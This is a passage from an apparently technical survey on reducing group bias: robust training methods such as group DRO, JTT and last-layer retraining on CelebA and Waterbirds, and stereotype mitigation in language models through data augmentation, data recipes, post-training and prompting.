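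|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two common classes | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Between common and rare classes | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between the two rare classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions is $\sqrt{R} - 1$ times the first learning time, or 2.16 times here, and it grows without limit as the imbalance increases. With weights, the delay is 0.13 times the first learning time here and never more than $\sqrt{2} - 1$ times, or about 0.41.

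The square root matters because singular values grow with the square root of class size. In this model, weights based on the full inverse frequency would overcorrect, and gradient descent would learn the rare classes first. But with unlimited data, full inverse weights are the right choice for maximising average accuracy across classes, so the best weights for learning speed can differ from the best weights for the final result.

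Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested weights on the handwritten digits described earlier, where $R$ is also 10. With full inverse-frequency weights, the network had learned every distinction by about step 70, instead of step 183. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also improved much earlier. The choice of digits affected the timing, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, but the network learned the rare classes faster with weights in every combination tested.

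### Why the benefit can disappear

In the simplified network, training with and without weights ends at the same outputs, $WH = Z$. Once the model fits an example perfectly, that example's gradient is zero, so its weight has no effect. Under the logarithmic loss the gradient never quite reaches zero, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis review earlier theory with a similar result. If a model can fit all its training data, very long training leads to the same decision rule whatever the weights.

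Loss weights have a lasting effect on a model that cannot fit everyone. In the one-parameter model described earlier, the majority's loss is lowest when the parameter is 0 and the minority's when it is 1, and the minority has 0.01 times the majority's influence. Ordinary training ends with the parameter at 0.0099. If the minority's loss is multiplied by 100, training ends at 0.5 instead, which reduces the minority's squared error from 0.98 to 0.25 but raises the majority's from almost zero to 0.25.

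For a large model, weights therefore work best with early stopping, or with enough weight decay to prevent a perfect fit. Long training can make weighting harmful. LaBonte and colleagues gave the rarer class in CelebA more weight and trained for about three times as many steps as usual, and their models' worst-group accuracy fell. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent most of the drop.

### Balanced sampling

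Developers can also balance the data. Subsetting discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Upsampling keeps every example but draws from each group equally often. On average, upsampling has the same effect on the gradient as weighting and carries the same risk of memorisation.

That risk can be large in CelebA. If a developer draws equally from the four combinations of hair colour and gender, each image of a blond man appears about 29 times in 162,770 draws, while the average image of a woman who is not blond appears 0.6 times. A large network can easily memorise the 1,387 images of blond men when it sees them so often. Subsetting avoids the repetition but leaves only 5,548 images.

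Balancing classes doesn't require group labels, as balancing groups does, but whether it helps depends on which class the small groups belong to. Blond people are the rarer class in CelebA, so subsetting by class, which discards examples from the larger class until the two are equal, keeps every blond man and raises their share from 0.85% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, one of the small groups, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Subsetting cuts that group from 184 images to about 56, and LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell. They propose discarding only some of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one to make up the difference. This combination did better than subsetting or upsampling alone on Waterbirds and on a collection of online comments, but subsetting was best on CelebA.

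Exact balance is not always necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how accurate the best linear classifier would be for each possible mixture of four groups, assuming normally distributed features. An exactly balanced mixture gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across groups, but a tenth of the mixtures they tried, many of them clearly unbalanced, reached at least 91.8%.

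They also use the slope of this accuracy to work out which group to add to first. On an artificial version of Waterbirds, upsampling to exact balance barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Upsampling towards the mixture their method recommended raised it to 54.1%. The paper's results for subsetting to exact balance can't be right, because they put worst-group accuracy (83.7%) above the average across groups (77.7%). The method depends on an estimate of how easily the model can recognise the group and the task, and a poor estimate could lead the developer to add to the wrong group.

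### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Fixed weights depend on group sizes, not on how well the model is doing. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and two co-authors introduced for neural networks in 2019, adjusts the weights during training. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give its objective in a form equivalent to

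$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(f)$$

where $L_g$ is the loss of group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ add up to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the method looks for a model $f$ whose worst group loss is as low as possible.

The algorithm changes the weights gradually. At each step it multiplies each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{sL_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $s$ controls the speed of adjustment. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model on the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $s = 1$, which is far higher than usual, the weights after one step are 0.27 and 0.73.

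Group DRO assumes that a high loss means the model could do better on that group, which is false if the group's labels are unreliable. If 25% of a group's labels are wrong at random, even the best possible predictions have an average loss of 0.56 on that group. The algorithm may keep raising the group's weight, making results worse for the other groups without improving true accuracy on this one. A large network can also reduce every group's training loss to nearly zero, which leaves almost no difference between groups for the method to correct. The original paper therefore stressed the need for regularisation, such as strong weight decay.

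### Upweighting early mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, needs no group labels for its training examples. The developer trains an ordinary model for a short time, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. The method relies on the early model following the group signal, so that most of its mistakes are on examples that conflict with that signal.

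Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this works. If a share $\alpha$ of examples is aligned and the early model departs from the group signal on a share $\epsilon$ of examples, then the proportion of its mistakes that are conflicting examples is

$$\frac{(1 - \epsilon)(1 - \alpha)}{\epsilon\alpha + (1 - \epsilon)(1 - \alpha)}$$

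With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. It falls to 32% if the early model follows the group less closely, with $\epsilon = 0.10$.

Mislabelled examples reduce the proportion further. Suppose that in the first case, 5% of the aligned examples have the wrong label. The early model's predictions differ from most of these labels, which count as mistakes too, so genuine conflicting examples make up only about 43% of the mistakes. The second model would put extra weight on hundreds of incorrect labels.

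JTT is also sensitive to the length of its first stage. It assumes that a model does worst on small groups early in training. LaBonte and colleagues point out that this assumption can be wrong if the developer balances classes by upsampling, because worst-group accuracy may then fall during training instead of rising. Developers usually choose the length of the first stage using validation data with group labels, so JTT still needs some group labels.

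### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned the task signal but still base its decisions on the group. In that case, correcting the last layer, which combines the network's features into a decision, may be enough. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson published in 2023, does this in four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
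3. Assemble a held-out set with equal numbers from every combination of group and label.
4. Train a new last layer on that set.

Retraining only the last layer is quick because it has few parameters, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set. It cannot help if the frozen part of the network never learned the task signal.

Some studies had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) by varying the group balance of each set separately. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it made results worse when the held-out set was less balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the held-out set's better balance rather than from retraining itself.

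Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a variant that uses no group labels in training, roughly balances the groups by weighting examples. Within each class, it weights every held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat{p}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the first model gave to the example's label and $\gamma$ is a hyperparameter. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9. AFR shares JTT's main weakness, which is that it also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, because a model that classifies them correctly gives their recorded labels a low probability.

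### Recent results on CelebA

The table gives results for recognising blond hair in CelebA, from a comparison by Garg and colleagues. NCT is their own method, and they took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. GEORGE and ExMap both sort examples into likely groups automatically. GEORGE uses the network's internal features, and ExMap uses maps of the image regions that influenced each decision.

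| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| DFR | Validation | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| NCT | None | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| ExMap | None | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| GEORGE | None | 53.7% | 94.6% |

Park and colleagues report a similar worst-group accuracy for group DRO, 89.0%. Resampling the data alone reached 87.4%, so a more complicated method has little left to gain. Their own method, which penalises differences between the network's representations of groups with the same label, reached 91.4%. Pan and colleagues measured 87.5% for DFR but 80.7% for AFR.

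Small differences in these results mean little. If blond men are as rare among the 19,962 test images as in the training set, there are about 170 of them, so each worst-group figure has a margin of error of around 5 points. Differences in training and in the choice of checkpoint can change the results far more. Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training is 40.3% in the table but 62.6% in Park and colleagues' comparison. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that a version of group DRO limited to the last layer reached 65.4% and 75.7% on two benchmarks, where published results for the full method were 91.4% and 88.9%. Developers should therefore rerun any method they are considering on their own data and compare it with a well-tuned balanced baseline.

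### Methods without group labels

NCT splits each class into an easy branch and a hard branch, according to whether the model classified each example correctly, and trains a separate output for each branch. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond people received 73% of the blond men. Like JTT, the method depends on the group signal being easier to learn than the task. Garg and colleagues warn that the branches no longer separate the groups if the minority is also easy to learn.

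Fazla and Hashemi use a measure of memorisation to choose which examples to keep. An ordinary measure of difficulty, such as the loss, would mostly identify birds against an unusual background, not birds that are hard to recognise. They therefore train two models. The first learns the shortcut on purpose, because after each epoch every example gets a weight of

$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

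An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05, so training concentrates on examples the model already predicts well.

The second model trains with the logarithm of the first model's probabilities added to its own outputs. Where the shortcut gives the right answer, the second model has little left to learn. Where the shortcut is wrong, the combined loss is high and the second model has to find other features. Fazla and Hashemi add up each example's loss over training in both models and use the two totals to select a subset of the training data. Each total estimates how much the model must memorise the example, and takes little compute. An ordinary network trained on 10% of Waterbirds chosen this way had a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than one trained on the full dataset. But if the first model learns part of the task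 along with the shortcut, the two totals no longer separate the two kinds of difficulty.

Gradients can also contain information about groups. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify people or other items linked in a graph. On seven artificial datasets, the difference between the average gradients of the two groups' misclassified examples had a correlation of 0.93 with the gap in positive predictions. Their method first trains a model that exaggerates the bias, then uses its gradients to decide which examples to upweight. But the signal is not always there. The two groups' gradients hardly overlapped on a German credit dataset but overlapped completely on Pokec-z, a social network dataset. A developer without group labels would have difficulty telling which case applied.

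When a method is said to need no group labels, its validation data is also worth checking. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that weights training examples by comparing them with a trusted reference set. On Waterbirds it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with group labels and 89.3% without. But the reference set was the Waterbirds validation set, in which birds and backgrounds are balanced. The version without labels therefore still benefited from groups that someone had already balanced, and it would lose that benefit if the validation set had the same bias as the training data.

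### Larger learning rates

A large learning rate can have an effect similar to weighting the training examples. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on shortcuts. This held for several artificial datasets and for a larger network trained on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose with the learning rate. The effect was at least as strong as that of the other settings they tried, including batch size and weight decay.

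Researchers suggest that larger training steps make a network's outputs grow quickly while it still follows the shortcut, which makes it confidently wrong on conflicting examples. Suppose 10% of examples conflict with the group signal, and the model's output favours the group's usual label by a margin of 1. Under the logarithmic loss, conflicting examples supply about 23% of the total pull on the parameters. If the margin grows to 5, they supply 94%, because the aligned examples have almost no loss left. In the researchers' experiments, networks whose loss had at some point come mostly from conflicting examples had the best accuracy on unbiased test data.

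Larger training steps can counter a shortcut only if enough correctly labelled examples conflict with it, because confident errors on mislabelled examples influence training just as strongly. Steps that are too large make training unstable, and Barsbey and colleagues excluded learning rates at which any run diverged or lost much of its accuracy. Their results concern shortcuts. In Jain and colleagues' linear model, the groups differed in variance instead, and larger steps increased the error most for the high-variance group.

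### What the change costs

Most of these methods lower average accuracy, partly because group membership does help predict the label. In the 70/30 example, the model that can identify the correct label for half of each group, and has only group membership to go on for the rest, is right 85% of the time. For people in group A with a negative label, it is right only 50% of the time. If training on balanced data makes the model ignore the group, it guesses at random where it has no other information, and its accuracy is 75% for every combination of group and label. Worst-case accuracy rises by 25 points, average accuracy falls by 10 points, and the BiasAmp score goes from +0.15 to −0.10.

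On CelebA, group DRO's average accuracy is 2.9 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training, which means about 580 more mistakes on the test images. It makes about 80 fewer mistakes on blond men but about 660 more on the other groups combined. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake harms each person. A developer should decide on an acceptable loss of average accuracy before seeing the results.

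### Choosing a change

The table matches the causes from earlier checks to a first change to try.

| What the checks show | First change to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A small group's held-out loss is still falling | Train for longer, or add weights to speed up learning | The model memorises the group's examples |
| A gap widens late in training | Choose an earlier checkpoint and confirm it with other seeds | Another bias may be worse at that point |
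| The network has learned the task signal but decides by the group | Retrain the last layer on balanced data | The held-out set is too small |
| The group is easier to recognise than the task, and group labels exist | Balance the groups by subsetting or resampling, then try group DRO | Too few conflicting examples, or unreliable labels in one group |
| The same, but without group labels | Try a larger learning rate, then upweight early mistakes | The method upweights mislabelled examples |
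| Only the decisions show amplification, not the probabilities | Adjust the cut-off and leave training alone | Accuracy may fall |
| One model cannot fit both groups | Use a larger model or more informative inputs | Weights would only move errors between groups |

The developer can then test the change as follows:

1. Set aside two held-out sets with group labels, one for choosing settings and checkpoints and one for the final result. About 250 examples of each combination of group and label give a margin of error of 5 points when accuracy is 80%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that choosing settings became unreliable when the validation data contained too few minority examples. With only ten, a single answer changes the group's accuracy by 10 points.
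2. If group labels are scarce, spend them on these held-out sets before labelling any training data. Delzer and Bender also tried an automatic tool for finding groups, but it had trouble with complicated features and very small groups.
3. Train the ordinary model for a fixed number of steps, save checkpoints, and record the loss and accuracy of every combination. Do the same with a simple balanced baseline.
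4. Inspect a sample of the examples that the new method would upweight most. If many have the wrong label, correct or remove them first.
5. Give every method the same number of trial settings, the same validation data and at least three seeds. Otherwise the method with the most tuning may win for that reason alone.
6. Among the checkpoints that meet the limit on average accuracy, choose the one with the best worst-group accuracy, averaged over its neighbours.
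7. Measure the chosen checkpoint once on the second held-out set, including its BiasAmp score. Keep the change only if the improvement is larger than the variation between seeds and the average accuracy is still within the limit.

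## Changing language model data and post-training

Balancing groups requires group labels, which ordinary text lacks. Language model developers can instead change the training text, the post-training that turns the model into an assistant, or the prompt. Any of these changes can improve a bias score without weakening the model's stereotypes.

### Telling a reduction from a shifted average

Suppose a model writes stories about mechanics, lawyers and nurses, and the developer counts how many of the characters in each occupation are women. The table shows two hypothetical changes to the model. The first quadruples the odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men) in every occupation. The second halves the differences in log odds between occupations and keeps the odds for lawyers the same.

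| | Mechanics | Lawyers | Nurses | Average distance from 50% | Nurses' odds divided by mechanics' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 20% | 50% | 25 points | 19 |
| All odds multiplied by four | 17% | 50% | 80% | 21 points | 19 |
| Differences halved | 10% | 20% | 33% | 29 points | 4.4 |

The first change brings the average closer to an even split but leaves the stereotype unchanged, since the odds that a nurse is a woman are still 19 times the odds that a mechanic is. The second change weakens the stereotype considerably, but the average distance from 50% grows because all three occupations now lean towards men. A developer therefore needs to measure both the overall share of women and the differences between occupations.

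Forced-choice tests have a similar weakness. If half of the test items have a male stereotype and half a female one, a model that always chooses "she" scores 50%, the supposed ideal.

### Swapping gendered words in the corpus

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, such as "she repaired the engine" for "he repaired the engine". If a corpus mentions 80 male engineers and 20 female ones, adding a swapped copy of every sentence gives 100 of each. Swapping the words without keeping the originals would reverse the imbalance, giving 20 men and 80 women.

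Counterfactual augmentation suits gender because English gendered pronouns come in pairs, such as "he" and "she." *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), which compares several debiasing methods, notes that the original work on augmentation dealt only with gender. To cover other kinds of bias, it uses anti-stereotyped sentences from StereoSet as the counterfactual text. A model trained this way needs to be tested on a different benchmark because it has already seen sentences like those in StereoSet.

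Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with pronouns in *Pythia*. They took four Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of pre-training (21 billion tokens) from a checkpoint. The text and its order were the same, but feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% (63 billion tokens) in the same way. The original runs served as controls.

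Stereotyped answers on WinoBias became less common in every model, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Gender bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Performance on LAMBADA barely changed.

Biderman and colleagues replaced pronouns in only one direction, so part of the improvement could come from a general shift towards "she". Such a shift alone can bring the score on a balanced test down to 50% but no further. If the test items were balanced, the reversal in the largest model therefore suggests that its associations with particular occupations changed too. A developer would need a milder version of the intervention, because a reversed stereotype is still a bias.

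*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a later test on a newer family of models, partway through pre-training. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank at both model sizes, and more in the 1-billion-parameter model, which was more biased. The gap shrank for both male- and female-stereotyped professions. A general shift towards one gender would have narrowed it for one set and widened it for the other, so the narrowing in both sets is better evidence of a real reduction in bias.

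Trhlik and colleagues applied augmentation to their small models from the start of pre-training, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. Bias grew less than in ordinary training, and after longer training the models performed almost as well as the ordinary ones. As a control, they duplicated sentences without swapping any words. This reduced bias only a little, so most of the effect comes from the swapped words rather than the extra text.

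### Changing which text goes in

A less targeted approach is to remove a source from the corpus or filter it for quality. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different data recipes, all with 1 billion parameters, 100 billion training tokens and the same settings. The table shows stereotype preference scores before and after some of the changes. Dolma 1.7, Falcon+CC and DCLM-Baseline are large text corpora, and FLAN is a collection of examples for teaching models to follow instructions.

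| Change to the data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Remove FLAN from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 55.3% | 61.0% → 61.4% |
| Remove code from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 57.1% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC by a general quality filter | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by the same filter | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
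| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by an educational filter | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

Most of the changes are within the margin of error, a little over 2 points for each score. The results for individual bias types are also mixed. Removing Reddit had conflicting effects on the race scores, as noted earlier, but brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. The general quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score on one corpus and lowered it on another.

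Blending two corpora had no steady effect either. As the share of DCLM-Baseline in a blend with Dolma 1.7 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, the StereoSet scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%.

Some apparent patterns may be due to chance. Removing any source from Dolma 1.7 raised the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance, but every comparison uses the same baseline model. If that model happened to score low on the 72 pairs in this category, every alternative would look worse. The comparison also includes only one training run per recipe. Across the 25 recipes, the overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 points across ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed. On StereoSet, the standard deviations were 1.1 and 0.8. The Pythia models were smaller and trained on other data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests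 that changing the recipe altered the overall score only slightly more than changing the seed.

The main exception is the educational filter, a classifier that picks out educational web pages. All four versions that Yahia and colleagues tested on DCLM-Baseline lowered the overall score on both benchmarks. The strictest version reduced the CrowS-Pairs score by 7 points, far more than differences between seeds are likely to explain, but the 2-point drop on StereoSet could be chance. FineWeb-Edu, a separate corpus of educational pages, scored an unremarkable 57.2% and 61.4%, so educational text does not guarantee low scores. The filter is worth testing with several seeds, along with a check that the model still predicts everyday language well. A model that has seen little informal text might score near 50% on CrowS-Pairs because it knows less about the kind of sentences in that benchmark.

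### More women after post-training

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions. OLMo 3 went through three such stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned from example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

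Gadhia and colleagues collected 19,200 stories from the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, using the base model and the model after each post-training stage. The stories were about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. Half of the stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender. For the other half, the prompts left the gender open, and a separate language model labelled the main character's gender. Its labels were correct for 90.5% of the stories whose prompts stated the gender.

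The table shows the odds of a female character relative to the base model's odds when the prompt didn't specify gender. The last column applies each odds ratio to an occupation in which half of the base model's characters are women.

| Model | Odds relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the base model has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
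| After RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

Each ratio compares a stage with the base model, so the ratios should not be multiplied. Most of the increase came with SFT. The later increases are small compared with the width of the intervals.

Occupation affected a character's gender far more than the training stage did. Across the four models combined, the odds of a female character were over a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters. Male-dominated occupations were the least likely to have female characters at every stage, so the stereotypes persisted even as the number of women rose. For all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of female characters exceeded women's share of the US workforce, and the difference grew at each stage.

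The odds ratios cannot show whether the stereotypes became slightly weaker or stronger, because the regression behind them applies the same multiplier to all occupations at each stage, as in the second row of the invented example. Measuring such a change would require letting the multiplier vary by occupation.

The SFT data do not explain the shift, because most of their mentions of these occupations are male and they contain only 7.7% more female-coded words than male-coded ones. A proportional increase would multiply the odds of a female character by about 1.08, not the observed 2.31. Counting only the main characters of stories in the data would give a closer comparison.

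When the prompt stated a gender, the stories showed a different bias. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the stories' content varied. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. Stories about women gained only 0.27 after SFT and showed no statistically significant gain after the other two stages. By these estimates, stories about men ended up more varied than stories about women. This difference largely disappeared when the prompt left gender open. A developer who tested only one kind of prompt would have missed either the surplus of women or the narrower range of stories about them.

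### The same shift in an older model

Thaler and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 7B, an earlier model. They compared the base model with the SFT version and the Instruct version, which went through both SFT and DPO. The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the generated texts was from 50%. The last row is the average over all 220 occupations.

| Sector | Base | After SFT | Instruct |
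|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Installation and repair | 40 | 27 | 18 |
| Protective services | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Administrative support | 12 | 24 | 31 |
| Healthcare support | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| All occupations | 35 | 21 | 25 |

On average, both later versions appear less biased than the base model, but the Instruct version is further from an even split than the base model in 9 of the 22 sectors. These scores do not record which gender is ahead, but the Instruct version over-represents women in most occupations. Post-training most likely raised women's share almost everywhere, which brought male-dominated sectors closer to balance and pushed balanced ones away from it. The first change in the invented example has the same effect.

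Here too, the model shifted in the opposite direction from the imbalance in its tuning data. In the SFT data, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference data for DPO, both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned towards men, but the imbalance was smaller in the accepted answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid the rejected answers moved the model towards women. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training on pairs in which both answers are equally imbalanced.

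Both studies changed the prompts along with the model. Base models cannot reliably follow instructions, so they received the beginning of a text to continue, while the later versions received an instruction or a question. The change in prompts may therefore explain part of the first and largest jump. Giving every version the same opening to continue would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model.

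### Looking inside the model

A change in behaviour need not mean that the model represents gender or race differently. Yahia and colleagues investigated this with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They used StereoSet sentences about gender, race and profession, and measured how strongly a model preferred each stereotyped sentence by the log-probability difference (LPD), the average log probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of its alternative. The method has three steps:

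1. Run the model normally and save its internal values, or activations. This gives the clean LPD.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word that identifies the group, such as "girls". This gives the corrupted LPD, which is usually lower because the model has lost much of the information about the group.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation. If the preference returns, that activation carries information that the preference depends on.

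The share of the lost preference that returns is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where NIE stands for normalised indirect effect. In OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the clean LPD for gender was 0.241. Noise lowered it by 0.096, to 0.145. Restoring the group word's activation in the first layer brought it back to about 0.212, which is 70% of the loss. After post-training the figure was 69%.

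The results were similar for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In all three families, mostly the same activations mattered before and after post-training. The researchers also copied activations between the base and post-trained models, in both directions. For the group word in the first layer, the copied activations worked almost as well as the model's own, with a difference in NIE of at most 0.024.

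This is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves the internal basis of these preferences largely intact, but the result may not be specific to bias. The weights had hardly changed, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.987 between matching matrices (1 means they point in the same direction), so activations for many other kinds of information might be just as interchangeable. A comparison with, say, facts about geography would show whether bias is unusually resistant to post-training.

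The noise also removed only 40% to 85% of the preference in the three base models. The rest may come from properties of the words, such as how common they are, or from group information that the noise did not remove.

The preferences stayed in the same location, but their strength changed somewhat. The table gives the change in clean LPD from before to after post-training, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

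| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% (+1.3 to +15.6) | −2.6% (−14.0 to +7.4) | +14.1% (+3.1 to +26.8) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% (−0.6 to +5.0) | −4.0% (−9.1 to +0.4) | +9.7% (+5.6 to +14.4) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% (−7.9 to +7.1) | −1.8% (−13.6 to +11.3) | −8.9% (−19.6 to +2.1) |

Only three of the nine estimates have intervals that exclude zero, and all three are increases. Five of the others are decreases, but all five could be due to chance.

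### Comparing debiasing methods

None of this post-training was designed to reduce stereotypes. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared eight methods that are. Four of them only change the prompt. The other four train the model further:

- SFT on anti-stereotyped responses.
- DPO on pairs in which the anti-stereotyped response is the better one.
- Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards helpful responses and penalises harmful ones.
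- Task Vector, which trains a copy of the model to be biased and then moves the original the opposite way. If $\theta$ stands for the original parameters and $\theta_{\text{biased}}$ for those of the copy, the new parameters are $\theta - (\theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta)$.

The table averages the published results for the four instruction-tuned models tested with every method. The bias-free score is the percentage of responses without a stereotype. Each BBQ question is about one of two people and lacks the information needed to answer it, while FairMT-Bench consists of longer conversations. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and on choosing the more plausible cause or effect (COPA).

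| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 58% | 69% | – | – |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 66% | 91% | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt: review and revise the answer | 75% | 87% | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 88% | 76% | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 81% | 95% | not tested | not tested |
| SFT | 56% | 74% | −0.1 | −0.3 |
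| DPO | 62% | 74% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Task Vector | 83% | 74% | −14.9 | −24.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 44% | 60% | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Prompting had the largest effects overall. In tests on five sizes of Qwen2.5, its benefits grew with model size, while those of the training methods stayed about the same. But a prompt works only when it is present, and some prompting methods need an extra call to the model. Rewriting the question can also change its meaning, which happened in about 4% of the long conversations.

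Among the training methods, DPO gave a small improvement on both tests with almost no loss of general ability. DPO worked about as well when trained on gender examples alone as on every bias type, whereas SFT needed the full range. Task Vector scored very well on BBQ but poorly on other measures. It cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on COPA, where guessing is right half the time, from 94% to 60%. Safe RLHF usually made the bias-free score worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that rewarding helpfulness made the models more likely to name one of the two people instead of answering that they could not tell.

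The BBQ prompt names two people and asks the model to choose one, so a model that picks at random and never declines would score 50%. Three of the four models started between 44% and 54%. A rise from 50% to 90% may therefore show that the model has learned to decline, which is the right response to these questions, and reveal little about whether its earlier choices were stereotyped. The score also counts anti-stereotyped answers as unbiased, so a model that always chose the person who defies the stereotype would score 100%.

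### Whether the change has to come during pre-training

The evidence from Yahia and colleagues supports the claim that ordinary post-training does not remove the stereotype preferences a model learned earlier. It does not establish their broader conclusion that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training. A bias that appears early in pre-training can also be treated later. In their pronoun experiment, Biderman and colleagues altered only the last 7% of training, long after such preferences normally appear, and still reversed the largest model's bias on WinoBias.

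The data recipes offer little support for the stronger claim either. None of them reduced every kind of bias, and even the educational filter has convincing results on only one benchmark. Their developers did not design them to reduce stereotypes, so a better recipe may still be possible. The swapping experiments are the best evidence that changing pre-training data can reduce bias, but they cover only gender.

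Post-training could still work if it targets stereotypes directly. The modest gains from DPO are some evidence for this, although a model can give better answers while its preferences between sentences stay the same. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same swapped text, for the same number of tokens, at three different points (early in pre-training, late in pre-training and after pre-training), then run the same bias tests on all three.

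### Checks before accepting a change

A developer can apply the following checks to any change in the data, post-training or prompts:

1. **Use a matched control.** Train a second model for just as long on text without the intervention. For augmentation, this means duplicating the sentences that the other model sees in swapped form. Use several seeds for both, on a smaller model if necessary.

2. **Separate the average from the differences.** For each occupation, calculate the logarithm of the odds of a woman before and after the change. The mean of these values shows the general shift, and their spread shows how strongly gender depends on occupation. A real reduction makes the spread smaller. Report male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped occupations separately, because a general shift moves their scores in opposite directions.

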